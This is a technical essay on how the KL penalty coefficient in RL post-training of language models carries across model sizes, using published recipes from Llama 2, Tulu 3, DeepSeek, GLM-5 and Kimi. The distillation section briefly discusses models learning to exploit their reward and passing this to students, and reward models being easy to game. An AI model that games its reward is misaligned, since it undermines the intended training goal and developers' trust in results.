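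A KL penalty can affect both how fast a model improves and the level at which its performance plateaus, so a β chosen from a brief sweep on a small model could easily be wrong for a long run. Khatri and colleagues left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because including early results made the fitted curves less reliable. Training with some design choices became unstable only after about 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours.

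### A fixed recipe across a model family

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, covered a much wider range of sizes. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on mathematics problems whose answers could be checked automatically. They repeated each configuration three times, then applied the same procedure to Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their objective included a KL penalty, but they kept the GRPO settings the same across sizes instead of tuning β for each model.

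Larger models learned more from the same amount of data, though the advantage levelled off above 32 billion parameters. If L is the share of test problems answered wrongly and X is the amount of data or compute, their results follow

log L = −k · log X + E

where k and E depend on model size. A formula for k fitted to the models up to 32 billion parameters closely predicted how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would improve.

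A fixed recipe can therefore work predictably over a more than hundredfold range of sizes, though it may not be the best recipe at each size. The levelling off above 32 billion parameters could be a real limit on large models, or it could come from a learning rate or β that suited the smaller ones better. Performance on a set of logic puzzles outside the training data also fell in the larger models. A stronger penalty might have prevented this, but testing that would require a sweep of β at those sizes.

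### A test that would settle the question

A direct test would train several sizes of one model family with every combination of β and learning rate. Four sizes from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, six values of β including zero, four learning rates and three seeds would take 288 runs. The learning rate has to vary because a fixed rate that suited only one size might make the best β appear to change with size.

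If compute is proportional to parameter count, the largest model would take about 70% of the total. A version that needs less compute could run the full grid on the three smaller models, use the results to predict the best settings for the largest model, and test only those settings and their neighbours on it.

The reward must keep the same scale at every model size, which rules out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Every run should use a fixed reference model and the same KL estimator, applied in the same place, either the reward or the loss. The penalty should apply to the KL of the whole response, but the logs should also include the KL per token in case larger models write longer or shorter answers.

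The test should also separate the effect of model size from the effect of the starting success rate. One set of runs could use the same questions for every model. A second set could use questions picked for each model so that all models start with the same mix of success rates. If the best β changed with size only in the first set, the starting success rates would be the likely cause.

The test also needs a measure of true quality that is not used in training. For a learned reward, this could be human judgement or a much stronger gold model. For mathematics or code, it could be a stricter check of the answers, along with tests of abilities that training does not cover. The reward model should stay the same size throughout the main grid, and a second grid could vary its size.

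*What's in a Tree?* (2026) scores the transfer of learning rates in pretraining by how much worse a large model does with the copied setting than with its own tuned one. The same measure suits KL coefficients. If a copied β gives 60.0% accuracy and the best β gives 60.5%, copying loses half a point, even if the two coefficients differ threefold. Both settings should be rerun with new seeds before the final comparison, because the best of 24 combinations will have scored highest partly by luck.

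The same runs could also compare four ways of choosing β for a large model: copying the small model's β, choosing the β that reproduces the small model's best realised KL, calculating β from the starting success rate, and setting β to zero. Scoring each method at several points during training would show whether the best choice depends on run length, provided the longest runs continue until the KL levels off.

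## The settings developers published for models of different sizes

Developers who use one training recipe at several model sizes sometimes publish the KL coefficient β for each, and these values show no consistent trend with size. β fell with size in Llama 2, rose and then fell in Tülu 3, and stayed the same in DeepSeek's R1-Zero models. In 2026, the teams behind some of the largest open models stopped penalising distance from a fixed reference model and now limit the gap between the policy and the copy of it that generates the training responses.

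### Recipes that cover several sizes

| Recipe | Policy size | β | Reward scale | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, PPO | 7B and 13B | 0.01 | Standard deviation of 1 | None |
| Llama 2 Chat, PPO | 34B and 70B | 0.005 | Standard deviation of 1 | None |
| Tülu 3, PPO | 8B | 0.05 | Fixed points for a correct answer | None |
| Tülu 3, PPO | 70B | 0.07 | Fixed points for a correct answer | None |
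| Tülu 3, PPO | 405B | 0.05 | Fixed points for a correct answer | None |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero-Qwen-32B, GRPO | 32B | 0.001 | Divided by each group's standard deviation | Every 400 steps |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, GRPO | 671B | 0.001 | Divided by each group's standard deviation | Every 400 steps |

Llama 2 Chat, which Meta released in 2023, comes closest to a controlled comparison. Meta used the same learning rate (1 × 10⁻⁶) and batch size (512) at all four sizes and trained each model for 200 to 400 iterations. It also normalised the reward scores, partly to balance them with the KL penalty. The only main setting Meta changed was β, which it halved for the larger models without giving a reason.

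Halving β may have changed little, because both values are small for rewards on this scale. At a drift of 20 nats, the KL penalty is 0.2 standard deviations of reward with β = 0.01 and 0.1 with β = 0.005. If the reward rises by half a standard deviation for each unit of √KL, the earlier formula implies that a long run would settle at about 625 nats with β = 0.01 and 2,500 with β = 0.005. The Pythia policies that ran words together had reached only 50 and 85 nats, so Meta's runs almost certainly stopped long before the penalty could balance the reward.

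The four models also started PPO from different positions. Meta had first sampled many responses from the 70-billion-parameter model and fine-tuned every size on the best ones, so the smaller models had already been trained to imitate a larger one. Meta checked successive versions for overoptimisation with a second, more general reward model and saw no sign of it. This suggests that the coefficients were not far too low, but it does not show that 0.005 suited the large models better than 0.01.

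In Tülu 3, β moved in the opposite direction between the two smaller sizes, rising from 0.05 to 0.07. For the largest model, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) lists a β of 0.05, a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁷ and a batch size of 1,856 in its model card, *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-405B*. Ai2 explains in *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) that cost limited its tuning at this size. It followed a principle of using lower learning rates for larger models but mentions no similar principle for β.

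Each batch took about 35 minutes on 256 GPUs, including the time to generate responses, update the model and copy its weights. The planned run of 300,000 responses, or about 162 batches, would have taken roughly 24,000 GPU-hours, and trying four values of β would have taken about 95,000. The team ran out of compute before finishing even one run, while accuracy on the MATH test set was still rising.

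At 405 billion parameters, training on MATH problems alone worked better than a mix of GSM8K and instruction-following data, whereas the smaller models benefited from more varied data. Reinforcement learning raised the largest model's MATH accuracy from 59.9% to 67.3%, but the 8-billion-parameter model's only from 42.0% to 43.7%. Both used β = 0.05, so the coefficient alone is a poor predictor of how much a model will gain.

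DeepSeek trained R1-Zero to reason by applying reinforcement learning to a base model, without example responses. It repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-32B, using the same β and reset interval. R1-Zero has 21 times as many parameters in total, but it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. Its 37 billion active parameters barely exceed Qwen's 32 billion, so the constant β covers a wide range of sizes only when measured by total parameters.

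DeepSeek's resets also weakened the restraint that β = 0.001 placed on the policy. By the β/i rule, ten rounds at that β restrain the policy as much as a single round at β = 0.0001, so a developer who copied the β without the resets would restrain the policy more than DeepSeek did.

In 2021, OpenAI researchers training GPT-3 models to summarise books chose β ad hoc to bring the realised KL into a reasonable range, much as an adaptive controller does. However, they swept the learning rate for each model size. The InstructGPT team also searched for a learning rate at each size and kept β at 0.02. Both teams evidently expected the learning rate to need more careful retuning than β, but neither tested this.

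### Putting two recipes on the same reward scale

We can't directly compare Tülu 3's β of 0.05 with the 0.04 that DeepSeekMath used for a 7-billion-parameter model, because their rewards are on different scales. DeepSeekMath divided its rewards by each group's standard deviation, while Tülu 3 awarded a fixed number of points for a correct answer. To compare the penalties, we have to divide Tülu 3's β by the standard deviation of its rewards.

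The 405-billion-parameter model solved 59.9% of the MATH test problems before reinforcement learning. If it solved the training problems at the same rate, a reward of 1 point per correct answer would have a standard deviation of √(0.599 × 0.401), or 0.49. With 10 points per correct answer, it would be 4.9. The model card doesn't give the number of points, so the table shows both cases.

| Recipe | Published β | β relative to the spread of rewards |
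|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Tülu 3 405B, 1 point per correct answer | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Tülu 3 405B, 10 points per correct answer | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Tülu 3's KL penalty is two and a half times as strong as DeepSeekMath's if the reward is 1 point, and a quarter as strong if it is 10 points. The larger reward is plausible because the card lists a 10-point penalty for responses that fail to end properly.

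This conversion accounts only for the reward scale, not the other differences between PPO and GRPO. A chart of β against model size that ignored both the reward scale and those other differences would mostly show each team's conventions.

### From a fixed reference to the sampling model

The 2025 recipes for DeepSeek-R1, Tülu 3 405B and NVIDIA's long reasoning runs all kept a KL penalty against a reference model, though DeepSeek and NVIDIA updated that model during training. Later recipes for large agent models focus on a different kind of drift.

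Large training runs use two copies of the policy: a sampler, which generates responses with software built for speed, and a trainer, which updates the weights. The copies can assign different probabilities to the same token because the sampler's weights are a few updates old, or because the two programs round numbers differently. The trainer then learns from responses that its own copy would have produced more or less often.

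*GLM-5* (2026) reports that such a mismatch made performance drop drastically after only a few steps of reinforcement learning. The model's attention mechanism selects the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens at each step, and the fast programs the developers tried for this selection could return different results for the same input. A slightly slower program that always gave the same result solved the problem, whereas a stronger pull towards the original model would not have made the two copies agree.

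For reasoning tasks, the GLM-5 team started from a method called IcePop and removed its KL penalty "to accelerate RL improvement". The remaining safeguard uses, for each token, the ratio

(probability under the trainer) / (probability under the sampler)

If the ratio is between 0.5 and 2, the token's update is multiplied by it. Outside that range, the token contributes nothing. For example, if the sampler gave a token a probability of 0.10 and the trainer gives it 0.15, the token's update is multiplied by 1.5. If the trainer gives it 0.25, the ratio is 2.5 and the token contributes nothing. PPO's usual clipping still applies.

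The GLM-5 team calls the upper limit β and sets it to 2. A reader comparing published recipes could easily mistake this for a KL coefficient 40 times as large as Tülu 3's.

Agent tasks need further precautions because the sampler can receive new weights several times during one long attempt. The GLM-5 team therefore saves each token's probability when the sampler generates it, and masks the token if the current policy's probability differs too much. They discard attempts that began with too old a version of the policy. They also clear the optimiser's state each time the sampler receives new weights, as Liu and colleagues did at each reference reset.

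*Kimi K2.5* (2026) combines masking with a penalty. Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, ignores a token's reward gradient when the logarithm of its probability ratio falls outside a fixed interval. It found this essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls. The objective also subtracts

τ · ( ln( π / π_old ) )²

for each token, where π_old is the version of the policy that generated the responses and τ sets the strength of the penalty. This is the k2 estimate of the KL multiplied by 2τ. Lambert writes that the Kimi recipes from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. For K2.5, it is more accurate to say that there is no fixed reference, since the squared term still penalises a form of KL drift. Moonshot doesn't give τ or the limits of the interval, so nobody can compare them with settings for smaller models.

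*Kimi K3* (2026) describes a much larger model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active per token. According to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, in the newsletter codepointer, Moonshot pauses generation once a set share of attempts has finished and resumes the rest in the next iteration. One attempt can therefore contain text from several versions of the policy. A per-token regularisation term handles the resulting mismatch.

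### What the new limits protect

Two papers from late 2026 explain more clearly why a penalty towards the sampler can help. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) points out that the advantages used in training describe what happens if the sampler's policy writes the rest of the response, so they become less reliable as the new policy moves away from the sampler. A penalty towards the sampler keeps the policy where the advantages are accurate, whereas the older penalty was meant to keep it where the reward model is accurate. In the paper's experiments, the reference changes every time the sampler receives new weights.

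Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, applies the formula for the optimal policy with the sampler μ as the reference. Taking logarithms and averaging over the sampler's responses gives

ln( π(y) / μ(y) ) = ( r(y) − average reward ) / β − KL(μ ‖ π)

The method adjusts the policy until the two sides match as closely as possible on the sampled responses. In the earlier two-response example, where μ gives each response a probability of 0.5 and β is 0.72, the right-hand side for A is 0.69 − 0.22 = 0.47. This matches a policy probability of 0.8 for A, since ln(0.8/0.5) is also 0.47.

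Zhang's method avoids multiplying updates by a probability ratio, which can become very large for rare tokens. A ratio of 1,000 has a logarithm of only 6.9. But the method's β still has to change with the reward scale.

Mask limits are easier to copy, because a probability ratio isn't measured in units of reward and applies to one token at a time. The right limit depends more on how closely the sampler's and trainer's probabilities match. For example, the GLM-5 sampler uses 8-bit numbers for speed, and a less precise sampler would push more tokens outside the same limits. A larger model might need different limits if its developers also change the numerical precision or the attention mechanism.

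Ratios are also a poor measure of how much the policy has changed. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.0003, the ratio is 3 and a limit of 2 masks the token, although its probability has risen by only 0.02 percentage points. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the ratio is 0.56 and the token is not masked, despite a drop of 40 percentage points. Lambert describes a newer method, DPPO, that masks tokens according to an estimate of the shift in probability.

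None of these limits controls the total distance from the original model. Penalising drift from the sampler is the same as resetting the reference each time the sampler receives new weights, so small permitted changes can add up.

### Distillation as a replacement for the fixed penalty

The GLM-5 team deals with lost abilities at the end of training. After separate stages for reasoning, agent tasks and general use, it runs a distillation stage in which earlier checkpoints act as teachers. The model writes its own responses to prompts from those stages, and each token receives the advantage

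ln( probability under the teacher / probability under the current model )

The average of this over the current model's responses is the negative of the KL divergence from the teacher. The stage therefore minimises the same quantity as a KL penalty, but without a task reward. The team says the stage quickly recovers skills from earlier stages. It has no β to tune, but developers still have to choose the teachers, the mix of prompts and the length of the stage.

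Kimi K3's training ends in a similar way. codepointer reports that Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine teacher models, covering three domains at three levels of reasoning effort. Moonshot then trained a final model on that model's own responses, using a clipped log-ratio to compare it with the matching teacher.

This arrangement is a reasonable way to handle forgetting, because the reasoning and agent stages can change the model freely and a later stage restores the abilities it lost. It gives less protection against a faulty reward. The teachers were trained with reinforcement learning, so a teacher that has learned to exploit its reward will transfer that behaviour to the student. A fixed penalty for diverging from the original model would at least have discouraged the exploitation.

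For general conversation, where automatic checks cover only part of what matters, the GLM-5 team combines rewards from rules, reward models that output a score and language models that write an evaluation. The team considers the scoring models easier to game and the written evaluations noisier. It also uses expert human responses as examples of style, because training only on model-generated text tends to produce wordy, formulaic answers. *GLM-5* does not compare these measures with a KL penalty, so they may complement one rather than replace it.

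### What a published coefficient can show

InstructGPT shows that training a model with more than 100 billion parameters can work at β = 0.02, and Tülu 3 shows the same for β = 0.05, each with the rest of its recipe in place. Without results for neighbouring values, they cannot show that either value was the best choice, or even that the penalty helped.

Comparing sizes within one recipe removes some differences between teams, but it doesn't isolate the effect of size. Tülu 3 changed its data along with β, and Llama 2's smaller models had learned from the largest one. With only two to four sizes per recipe, no statistical adjustment can separate these effects from that of size. Using a lower coefficient for larger models in Llama 2 and a higher one in Tülu 3 could both have been good decisions, or neither might have mattered.

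Publication habits probably make β appear to transfer better between model sizes than it does. A team that doesn't have the compute for a sweep will usually start with the small model's value and change it only if the run goes badly. If the run goes well enough, the report lists the same β at both sizes, even if another value would have done better. If the run fails, the team may fix the problem and publish only the final setting. In both cases, readers don't see results at other values of β, which would show how sensitive the large model is to it.

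Most of the evidence comes from developers who release their models' weights. Moonshot acknowledges that Kimi K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and the developers of those two models disclose little about their training settings. The shift away from fixed references is therefore well documented for GLM-5 and the Kimi models, but the leading closed laboratories may not have made it.

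Recipes would be much more informative if developers published the realised KL next to β. Ai2 plotted the KL, reward and response length for its 405-billion-parameter run. Matching curves for the 8- and 70-billion-parameter models, measured on the same prompts with the same estimator, would show whether β values of 0.05, 0.07 and 0.05 for the 8-, 70- and 405-billion-parameter models, respectively, kept the three policies at similar distances from their reference models. Developers already log the KL in runs with a KL penalty, so publishing it would need no extra training.
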